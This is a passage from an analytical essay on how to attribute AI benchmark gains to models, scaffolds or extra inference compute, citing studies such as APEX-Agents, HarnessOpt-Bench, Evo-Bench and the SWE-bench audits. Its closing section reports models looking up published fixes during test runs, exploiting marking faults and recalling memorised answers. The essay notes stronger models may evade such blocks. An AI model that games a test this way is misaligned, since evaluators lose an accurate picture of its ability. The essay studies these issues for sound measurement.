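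In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) collected the data to check this. They tested eight models on 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, such as working out a ratio from a company's valuation spreadsheet. Every model ran in the same ReAct loop and tried each task eight times. An attempt passed only if it met all of the task's criteria.

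| Result | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 24.0% | 23.0% |
| At least one success in eight, if independent | 88.9% | 87.6% |
| At least one success in eight, measured | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Eight successes in eight, if independent | about 0.001% | about 0.001% |
| Eight successes in eight, measured | 13.4% | 11.0% |

One model has the best single-attempt rate, 24.0%, and another has the best eight-attempt rate, 40.0%. Both fall about 50 percentage points short of the rate the formula predicts.

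The formula fails here because 24% is Gemini 3 Flash's average over all the tasks, not its chance on each one. It solved about 64 of the 480 tasks every time and about 304 never. Repetition could help only on the other 112, where about 45% of its attempts succeeded. Failures on the same task are correlated because whatever caused the first one, such as a missing skill or an ambiguous instruction, is usually still there on the next attempt. By the eighth attempt, one more try added at most one percentage point for any model.

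Most scaffolds couldn't reach even 36.7% with eight attempts, because they would have to identify the successful one. Vidgen and colleagues had the experts' criteria for this, and a user wouldn't. A majority vote needs no criteria, but it can lower the success rate. If all of a model's wrong attempts at a task give the same wrong answer, a vote over five attempts raises a 60% success rate to 68% but lowers a 30% success rate to 16%.

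Spending more tokens within one attempt did not guarantee success either. Gemini 3 Flash used about five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 and scored only one point higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a model passed a task in some runs and failed it in others, the successful runs took about six fewer steps on average.

These results limit how much a critic can attribute to plain repetition. Using eight times the computation raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by at most 12.7 points, and nearly two thirds of the tasks remained unsolved. Solving those would take a better model, or a scaffold that does something different on each attempt.

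### Ord's case that run-time compute bought the gains

Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that training models to reason has helped mainly by letting them reason for much longer. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run at several reasoning lengths, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was the newer model's starting point. On a chart of score against the logarithm of tokens used, the newer model's results lie close to a straight line, and the older model is slightly below it. The vertical gap between the older model and the line is the gain at equal token use, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

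| Benchmark | Gain at equal token use | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, and users pay for that on every question. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the improvement to training and half to longer reasoning. But even with its reasoning mode off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the improvement they credited to training may have come from longer answers.

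Ord's shares depend on the order of the changes, as in the CORE-Bench example. He changes the model first, with a small token budget, and then raises the budget. The reverse order would need scores for the older model with 30 times as many tokens. If the older model had gained nothing from them, the 28 points on MATH would have required both the training and the extra tokens. Ord accepts that the training taught the model to use longer reasoning productively. His figures are therefore good evidence that the gains take a lot of computation to use, but weaker evidence that the model contributed little to them. They also come from one pair of models.

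In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord extends the argument to METR's time horizons. He divides a model's cost on a task by the hours a person would need, then compares that hourly rate with a human engineer's $120. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord considers moderate evidence that rising run-time compute partly drives METR's trend.

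The correlation is weak and covers few models. Ord also suspects that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. The models' ranking can also change with the token budget. At small budgets, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5, which both had more reinforcement learning, so a test with a small budget could have shown models getting worse.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. Suppose one model completes one-hour tasks for $10 each and its successor completes four-hour tasks for $40 each. The cost per task has quadrupled, but the work still costs $10 an hour, so the progress didn't come from spending more relative to human wages. If the four-hour tasks cost $160 each, or $40 an hour, some of the progress might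 have come from spending more. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not, but illustrates this with made-up data. Ord's hourly rates already allow for the length of the task, so the disagreement is about whether those rates are really rising, and METR's chart has too few data points to settle it.

### How fast the cost of a given ability falls

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. Its main objection is that Ord looks at leading models when they are new and most expensive, and that the cost of reaching the same level later falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total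 cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

Epoch AI adds that the trend could slow and that benchmarks may exaggerate it. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

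Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, since the newest abilities can keep getting more expensive while each older one gets cheaper. The FrontierMath example also counts against the plateau claim, because higher spending can't explain how GPT-5.2 matched the older model's accuracy with less than an eighth of the tokens and at a lower total cost.

*The Price of Progress*, an MIT study by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), gives a more systematic estimate by combining Epoch AI's scores and token counts with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the price of a given level of performance fell about five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value, while the price of running the current best-scoring model rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. Both can happen at once. If the price of computation for a given result falls tenfold but a slightly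 better result needs a hundred times as much computation, the best result becomes ten times as expensive.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a fixed cost. They converted each score *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and fitted a yearly rate of improvement, first without and then with the cost of the run in the equation. The table below uses their rates for the best-value models to show what a score of 50% would become after a year.

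| Benchmark | Data points | Cost free to rise | Cost held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 79% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 75% | 71% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 42 | 93% | 90% |

On GPQA Diamond, the rate of improvement falls by about half, which supports Ord. On the other two benchmarks it falls by less than a fifth. On SWE-bench Verified, which matters most for the scaffold claim, most of the improvement seems to remain at a fixed cost. But that estimate is based on 13 data points. The matching estimate is that prices on that benchmark fell 4.7-fold a year, but its 90% range includes no fall at all.

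Prices fall partly because competition cuts profit margins and hardware gets cheaper. After allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms, which they define to include better training data, cut prices about threefold each year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to track the price per completed task, but its results did not show whether that price was rising or falling. The study had token counts only from July and August 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. Anyone repeating Gundlach and colleagues' analysis will need evaluators to record token use during each run.

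### Three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench Pro

Vats and Golev found the 40-fold gap in token use between scaffolds by testing Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks. Each attempt had a limit of 15 minutes. They calculated token use by dividing all the tokens a system used, including those from failed attempts, by the number of tasks it solved.

| Scaffold | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
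|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

With only 50 tasks, MiniMax's 8-point gap is the only difference in success rates that comes close to being distinguishable from chance.

The 40-fold figure is also doubtful, because Goose's tokens are counted differently from those of the other two scaffolds. Its totals average no more than about 750 tokens a turn, which is very low for a scaffold that has to send instructions and a growing history with every call. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because Goose's output does include totals, but they also list differences in token accounting among its likely causes. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK count tokens the same way, and OpenCode used only 1.4 times as many per solved task as OpenHands-SDK with Qwen and 1.8 times as many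 with MiniMax.

*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, reports a similar test that found differences closer to these. It compares Claude Code, Codex and a scaffold called Pi on 64 programming tasks with two open-weight models. The systems solved between 44% and 52% of the tasks, and with the same model, one scaffold used up to 2.5 times as many input tokens as another. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a full run cost about $23 in Codex and $45 in Claude Code or Pi. These figures leave out some runs in which Pi got stuck in a loop, so Pi's real costs would be higher. A twofold difference in cost is still large enough to distort a comparison of models if each one runs in a different scaffold.

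### What equal spending lets us credit to the model

If an old and a new model run in the same scaffold with the same budget and the new one scores higher, the gain comes from the model rather than the scaffold or higher spending, unless the test is flawed. A scaffold that suits the newer model better may still have widened the gap. The comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5 by 27 points on SWE-bench Verified comes close to this design, since Sol used fewer tokens per task. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's higher-scoring runs mostly cost less than its lower-scoring ones, so spending alone doesn't explain those differences.

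No unit makes the budgets perfectly equal. A dollar buys more computation than it did a year ago, so a comparison at equal dollars counts cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as improvements in the new model. A comparison at equal token counts gives a larger model more computation, because it uses more per token. Outsiders rarely know how much computation a commercial model uses, so the best they can usually do is report both comparisons. If the new model leads in both, the conclusion that it is better is fairly safe.

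Points that a new model gains only with a larger computation budget are harder to attribute. Testing the old model with the same larger budget helps show where they came from. If the old model's score rises as much, the extra computation explains the gain. If its score stays flat, the gain required both the new model and the extra computation. In that case, a buyer has to pay for the extra computation on every task, but couldn't have bought those points at any price a year earlier.

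The same rule applies to scaffolds. A scaffold that raises a score by tripling the spending has to beat a plain loop given three times its usual budget. But one that leaves the score unchanged may still have made a large contribution by cutting the cost. On HAL's benchmarks, a better scaffold could sometimes reach the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

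## Crediting models that are trained in their scaffolds or write them

The comparisons so far treat the model and the scaffold as separate parts that a tester can swap one at a time, but developers increasingly build the two together. They train models inside the scaffolds they sell, train them to do jobs that scaffolds used to do, and have begun to let models write scaffolds. This makes the scores harder to interpret, even though a tester can still swap the parts.

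### Reinforcement learning inside a product's scaffold

This training resembles the reinforcement learning on checkable problems described earlier, except that the model makes every attempt through the scaffold. The developer puts a software project in an isolated environment, starts the scaffold with its usual prompt and tools, and lets the model work until it submits. The scaffold's code stays the same, but the model gets practice with the scaffold's tools, error messages and way of shortening a long history.

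Cursor, which sells a code editor, says it made its model Composer 2 by training the open model Kimi K2.5 further on code, then running reinforcement learning in realistic sessions with the same tools and scaffold that customers use. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer, the model has about ten tools, which it can call one after another or in parallel. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that some tools are hard to describe briefly in a prompt, and that training can teach the model the best way to use them. He thinks Composer would know what to do even without a prompt.

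OpenAI (2025) wrote in May that it had trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, on real coding tasks and taught it to keep running tests until they passed. Gabriel Chua, an engineer at the company, later wrote that Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness". Willison (2026), a programmer, called this the first such acknowledgement he had seen from an OpenAI insider. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic benefits from tuning Claude and Claude Code to each other, but say their data can't show it.

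### Whether this training ties a model to its scaffold

Small models often become dependent on the scaffold they were trained in. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights in a scaffold called ZeroClaw, then tested it in two scaffolds it had never used. The paper also trained a second copy in all three.

| Training | Score in ZeroClaw | Score in OpenClaw | Score in Codex |
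|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| In all three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone raised the model's score by 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, but by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in the other two scaffolds. The gap is smaller relative to the starting scores, which rose by 42% in ZeroClaw and by 29% and 38% in the others. But training in all three scaffolds raised the score in Codex by 20.3 points, so training in ZeroClaw alone missed most of the gain that was possible in Codex.

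Some of what a model learns can be specific to the format of its input. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes a model that succeeded on 85.0% of its tasks after training. Reversing the order of the fields in its input cut its success rate to 19.2%, even though the correct actions stayed the same.

*DCAS* (2026) tested four fine-tuned programming models in four scaffolds, and each did worse in at least one scaffold it had not been trained in. But training can't explain all of the differences. Before this fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B's scores already ranged from 8.0% to 29.0% across the scaffolds, and two of the fine-tuned models at first failed completely in Claude Code because of a context-length conflict.

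Leading commercial models seem less dependent on a particular scaffold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code led by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in the other three scaffolds.

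Two studies tested models in scaffolds native to other model families. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 research tasks in Claude Code, in each model's native scaffold and in OpenCode. Total scores were similar, and the models ranked in the same order each time. *RefCraft* (2026) found a slightly larger advantage for native scaffolds on 32 web-design tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.0 in Codex, its native scaffold, and 51.3 in Claude Code, while Kimi K3 scored 43.1 in Codex and 49.4 in Claude Code. With so few tasks, these gaps are only suggestive.

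A model's better performance in its own developer's scaffold doesn't prove that training made it dependent on that scaffold, because developers also write scaffolds to suit their models. *kw-bench* (2026) traces some failures to such scaffold design. Claude Code passed PDF pages to another company's model as images, which suits Claude's vision but filled the other model's context. Codex offered patch and search tools in a format that the other model couldn't call. Some models still work well in scaffolds from other developers. In *DAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 did much better in a third-party scaffold than in Codex, and Claude Code was the best scaffold for three of four Qwen models on a numerical test.

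Commercial models may also depend less on one scaffold because their developers train them in many. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in a single scaffold can come to rely on one command format, on one arrangement of the history, or on the scaffold to tell it when to reflect and when to stop. The paper's remedy is to vary the scaffold during training. Xiaomi similarly uses many small scaffolds built from interchangeable parts, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). This doesn't always work, since one model in *DCAS* had trained on several formats and still depended on them.

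### How to credit the gain from such training

The simplest choice is to credit the model with the whole gain, because its weights changed and the scaffold did not. On this view, the model in *OpenForgeRL* improved by 13.5 points, which is the right figure for a customer who will use the model in ZeroClaw.

To measure how much better the model is in general, one could count only the gain that carries over to unfamiliar scaffolds, here 3.3 to 4.6 points, and credit the rest to the combination of model and scaffold. I would use the carried-over gain to judge the plateau claim, because it excludes most of what the model learned about one interface. It can be too low if the unfamiliar scaffold has faults, so a tester should try several.

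*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* separates two influences on a model's score. The ceiling is what an ideal model could achieve in the scaffold, and the mismatch is what the actual model loses because it is adapted to a different one. A new scaffold can raise the ceiling and still lower the score of a model trained in the old one. In the paper's experiments on web tasks, every new scaffold that did this beat the original system once the model had trained in it. Experiments that swap scaffolds around a fixed model, as most in earlier sections do, can therefore underrate a good new scaffold, which favours the critics.

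### Jobs that move into the weights

Step-by-step prompting was the first well-known scaffold function to become part of the model, and summarising long histories is a more recent one. TestingCatalog's *Cursor trained Composer to self-summarize through RL* (2026) quotes Cursor as saying that it trained Composer to do this with reinforcement learning instead of a prompt, and that this halved the errors caused by summaries. Chua likewise says that Codex models learn in training to use tools, check repeatedly and condense long histories.

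Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it was close to its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers built their scaffold to clear the context and start a fresh session with written handover notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not have the problem and that the resets had become "dead weight".

A March 2026 post by an Anthropic engineer describes a larger scaffold for building whole applications. One copy of the model expanded a short request into a plan, a second built the application one feature at a time, and a third tested it like a user. With Opus 4.5, the full scaffold cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a playable game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. When Opus 4.6 arrived, the engineer stopped dividing the work into features, and the builder still worked coherently for more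 than two hours.

He kept the planner, because without it the model built less ambitious applications. He also kept the tester, but ran it after the build instead of after every feature. It still found missing functions in a music program, including a record button that didn't record. An earlier, drastically reduced scaffold had not matched the original's results. These are one engineer's judgements of a few runs, and he did not give the single agent 20 times its usual budget. They suggest which parts mattered but don't measure how much.

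Better models also led Anthropic to add parts. At first it kept the scaffold and working files in one container because earlier models couldn't manage several environments. Later models could, but a crash in that container then lost the state of every environment. The engineers moved each session's record outside the container and gave the model a standard way to call any number of environments. They also put passwords and access tokens out of reach of code the model writes. Astra, similarly, still did much better on ARC-AGI-3 in a scaffold that managed its memory.

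An old scaffold can also become harmful. *JoMoHa* (2026) describes a model that continued training while its scaffold stayed the same. The later version finished one household task in 14 turns without the scaffold but hit the 50-turn limit with it, because the scaffold hadn't recorded that an object was already clean. But removing the scaffold did not restore the model's earlier overall performance, so the model had apparently also come to rely on it.

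### When the model and the scaffold do the same job

In the CORE-Bench example, the newer model and scaffold achieved more together than separately. The opposite happens when a new model learns to do what the scaffold already did. Suppose a scaffold includes a planner, and the new model has learned to plan without it. The planner then helps only the old model.

| | Plain loop | With a planner |
|---|---|---|
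| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 55% | 55% |

The new model adds 15 points in the plain loop and nothing with the planner. Likewise, the planner adds 15 points with the old model and nothing with the new one. Averaging over the two orders in which they could be added credits each with 7.5 points, although either alone could have produced the whole gain.

When Liu and Han switched off the reasoning mode of a small Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. The fuller scaffolds may have made up for the missing reasoning, but the 11-point drop amounts to only five tasks.

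When a model takes over a job from its scaffold, we could credit the model, which now has the ability, or the people who first wrote the job into a scaffold. Crediting the model is the choice we can check by experiment, and it shows whether models have improved. Crediting the people is more useful for deciding whether to fund work on scaffolds. If developers learn from a scaffold's planner what to train next, the planner has contributed to progress even after they delete it. This supports a modest version of the scaffold claim, in which scaffolds supply ideas, but not the claim that models have stalled, because the model had to acquire the ability before developers could delete the planner.

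### HarnessOpt-Bench

Several groups have tested whether models can improve scaffolds themselves. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, called optimizers, a simple scaffold to rewrite so that another model, the target, would score higher. The target stayed the same throughout each task. Each optimizer could see detailed results on one set of problems and total scores on a second. A third set stayed hidden until the optimizer had chosen its final version.

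They measured the share of the possible improvement that the optimizer achieved:

*g* = (*new score* − *starting score*)/(1 − *starting score*)

On OfficeQA, a test of answering questions from documents, the starting scaffold scored 34.1%. Claude Opus 5's gain of 0.63 brings the score to about 76%.

The optimizers also need a scaffold to work in. Each ran in its native scaffold and in OpenCode, a scaffold common to all of them. The table gives the gain in the native scaffold first, then the gain in OpenCode.

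| Optimizer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 / 0.14 | −0.03 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.17 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.28 |

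Over 111 runs, changing the optimizer moved the gain by 0.142 on average, and changing the scaffold it worked in moved it by 0.079. As in any such grid, the ratio depends on which models the researchers included, and two of these five are cheaper models. OpenCode won 11 of the 20 comparisons and the native scaffolds won nine. Opus 5 did at least as well outside Claude Code on every task, while both GPT models did much better in Codex on GAIA. (There the starting scaffold didn't work at all, so the optimizer had to build one.)

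The most useful result for judging progress compares successive releases of the model that improves the scaffold. With everything else fixed, the gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49 across five GPT releases. Across five Claude Opus releases, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 but did not rise every time. Newer models, at least from OpenAI, were much better at improving the same scaffold.

### Evo-Bench

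The second benchmark compares scaffolds written by models with scaffolds written by people. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve a minimal scaffold for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The final test had 448 hidden tasks.

| Scaffold | Search | Office work | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7% | 38.4% | 48.4% | 29.7% |
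| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 41.6% | 59.4% | 46.3% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 39.7% | 56.3% | 45.8% |
| Written by people | 46.7% | 43.9% | 56.3% | 47.5% |

Sol added 16.6 points overall, and about 13 of them came from search. The starting scaffold had only a shell, so Sol wrote tools for searching the web and cleaning up pages. These tools are useful, but they mostly provide what any ordinary search scaffold already has. Huang and colleagues also selected tasks on which better scaffolds tended to score higher, so the gain would probably be smaller on a random set.

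They conclude that models can surpass human engineering on the general tasks. Sol's lead on those tasks is 3.1 points, or two tasks out of 64, and each model had only one run. The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that a model can nearly match existing scaffolds when it has tests to work against. Sol's run cost more than $500, while DeepSeek V4 Pro added 9.4 points for under a dollar.

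### Who gets credit for a scaffold that a model wrote

These gains belong to the scaffold under the rule of changing one part at a time, because the target model's weights never changed and restoring the old code would erase the gain. This answer is right for someone choosing what to install.

But the code was good because a capable model wrote it, and an older model with the same budget would often have written worse code. In judging whether models are still improving, the credit should therefore go to the model that wrote the code. Marcus's argument from Claude Code is harder to apply here, because the rule-based software would then be a product of the language model and not an alternative to it.

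Whether the model or the scaffold gets credit for a tool also depends on when the model writes it. Opus 5 wrote its scripts during the scored ARC-AGI-3 runs, so they counted as part of its performance in the scaffold it was given. If it had written the same tools beforehand, a tester would have credited them to the scaffold. To keep the two apart, a tester can report the score with the starting scaffold, the score with the rewritten one, which model did the rewriting, and how much the rewriting cost.

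### Whether scaffold gains are temporary

The argument that a scaffold's gains are temporary is that each part of it makes up for a weakness that a later model may not have. Liu and Han provide some of the best evidence for this. On their 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5's results in a year-old release of Claude Code and in a current one differed by at most one task. They also cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain for a fixed model while nearly doubling its token use. Liu and Han's own test could easily miss a difference of a dozen points, and it doesn't show how an older model would do in the new release. Still, theirs is one of very few studies that compare an old scaffold with a new one.

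Stronger models also tend to gain less from scaffolds that models write. When GLM-5.2 rewrote the scaffolds in *Evo-Bench*, a small Qwen model gained 15.3 points, DeepSeek V4 Flash 13.8, and GLM-5.2 itself 10.4. *HarnessX* (2026) likewise found the largest gains where the starting scores were lowest. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds built for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stronger of the two target models, lowered its score in 9 of 20 cases.

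Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay at least as important as they are now. Anthropic's engineer similarly argues that useful scaffolds move to harder tasks as models improve. Michael Bolin, who leads the open-source part of Codex, told Turing Post that the model will dominate the experience but that there is still "a lot of room for innovation in the harness". *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) provides some experimental support, since scaffolds that gave the model more information helped larger models more than smaller ones. Models that write scaffolds cheaply could also make it practical to have one for every kind of task.

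I find the temporary view more convincing for any fixed set of tasks, because several kinds of evidence support it. That doesn't mean scaffolds will matter less overall. The tester in Anthropic's scaffold became unnecessary for simple applications but remained useful for harder ones, and a benchmark of simple applications would have missed its remaining use. To find out whether the total contribution of scaffolds is growing, researchers would have to measure it each year on tasks that the best models of that year can only just do. None of these studies has done that.

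## Ruling out leaked answers, faulty tests and cheating

Scores can rise even if neither models nor scaffolds have improved. A model may have seen the answers during training, the tests may be faulty, or the model may find a way to pass without doing the task. Even a steep rise in scores with an unchanged scaffold may therefore not be real progress. Leaked answers are the most serious problem for the comparisons so far, because memorised answers are stored in the model's weights. When only the model is swapped, a gain from memorised answers looks like an improvement in the model's ability.

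| What goes wrong | Effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contained the answers | Too high | Use tasks that nobody had published when training ended |
| Tests reject correct work | Too low, with a ceiling below 100% | Have engineers solve the task from its description, then run the tests on their solutions |
| Tests accept incomplete work | Too high | Have someone who knows the project review the work that passed |
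| The model looks up the answer or exploits a fault in the marking | Too high | Close the gap, run the task again and compare the scores |

### Tests that reject correct repairs

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark, which it had created in 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

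They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details that the description never mentions. For example, one task is to add type information to the diagrams that Pylint, a code checker, can draw. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it has no function with that name. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour beyond what is described. The description of one mathematical task covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven had various other faults.

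The 82 problems are about 16% of the 500. If their tests rejected every correct solution, no model could honestly score above about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's evaluation, failing only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82.

A model could solve some of the faulty problems without having seen the answers. OpenAI describes these problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable, and a good programmer might happen to choose the name `get_annotation`. The benchmark's developers have also repaired some technical issues over the years. But a model could also have remembered the original fix, or found it online if the tester left internet access on, and a score of 95% or more doesn't show which of these happened.

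The 84% ceiling is uncertain. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. Opus 5 scores above both estimates.

The faults therefore cast doubt on some of the gains reported earlier. Of the 28 points between GPT-5 and Opus 5, about 13 lie above the 84% line. The steep rise on tasks that take an engineer one to four hours is also less convincing, because OpenAI found the faults among problems o3 struggled with, which presumably include many of these tasks. The rise from GPT-4o's 22% to GPT-5's 65% is more reliable, because it took place well below 84% and tests that reject correct work can only lower a score.

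### Fixes that models remember

Contamination means that a model's training data contains a benchmark's problems or answers. It is hard to avoid here because the tasks come from popular public projects whose fixes anyone can read.

OpenAI first noticed signs of leaked answers in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them involved Django, a framework for building websites. The tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which was correct.

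OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over up to 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit any memorized answers. All three reproduced details from some of the real fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new rule for valid usernames, and the line numbers where it belonged, from only a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from code that a fix had removed. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for another task from part of the task's description. GPT-5 had the real fixes and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

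OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. It doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, and a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out. Running one model on these tasks and on equally difficult ones written after its training ended would give a better estimate of how much exposure raises its score.

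GPT-4o's training data could also have included many of the same fixes, since the benchmark dates from 2023 and uses issues that programmers had already resolved. Contamination therefore explains a gain between two models only if the newer one was trained on the answers more often or memorized them better. Both are plausible, since developers now train more heavily on code, but neither effect has been measured.

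### The replacement benchmark and its repair

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

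Some of these faults raise scores. The agents found tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix in 4.1% of the tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%. Leaving those out, roughly 23% to 25% of the benchmark had faults that could make a correct solution fail. If they always did, a model could score at most 75% to 77% without leaked answers or cheating, and the best published score was already higher. As with the older benchmark, either many of the faulty tests do accept correct solutions, or some models benefited from leaked answers or cheating.

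Dan and colleagues tried to remove both doubts when they made SWE-Bench Pro V2. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, so they changed or dropped 66% of the original set. Most repairs either fixed the grading software or added to the description a requirement that the tests already enforced. They never changed a test to match a description. For each rewritten description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its fix had to write a solution from the text alone that passed the hidden tests.

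A faulty task description can hide what a system can do. One task asks for a scan of the applications on a Mac, and its test requires the name "Sample" for a file called Sample.app. The description didn't say to drop the ".app" ending, and every system failed. After the engineers added that requirement, all five systems solved the task. Of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, 18 had gone unsolved in every configuration the researchers had tried.

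The repair also showed how much a model can gain from looking answers up. On the old version, one leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those after the researchers blocked the site. Chance could explain some of the loss, since results vary between runs. But Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the same benchmark in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after such leaks were blocked, and only 15 of its failures became passes. If chance were the main cause, the two numbers would be much closer.

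With the tasks repaired and lookup blocked, Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of them in Claude Code, so its high score there doesn't depend on faulty tests or on finding the fixes during the run. It could still have remembered the fixes, which were public before Anthropic trained it, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions can't prevent this.

Looking up answers doesn't seem to have inflated every published score. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran several models on the original SWE-bench Pro in one plain scaffold, hid the projects' later history and blocked GitHub. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with the 51.6% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with 53.4%. GPT-5.4, run in Codex under the same restrictions, scored 54.7%, three points below OpenAI's figure. CAIS warns that its precautions may be incomplete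 and that stronger models may get around them.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

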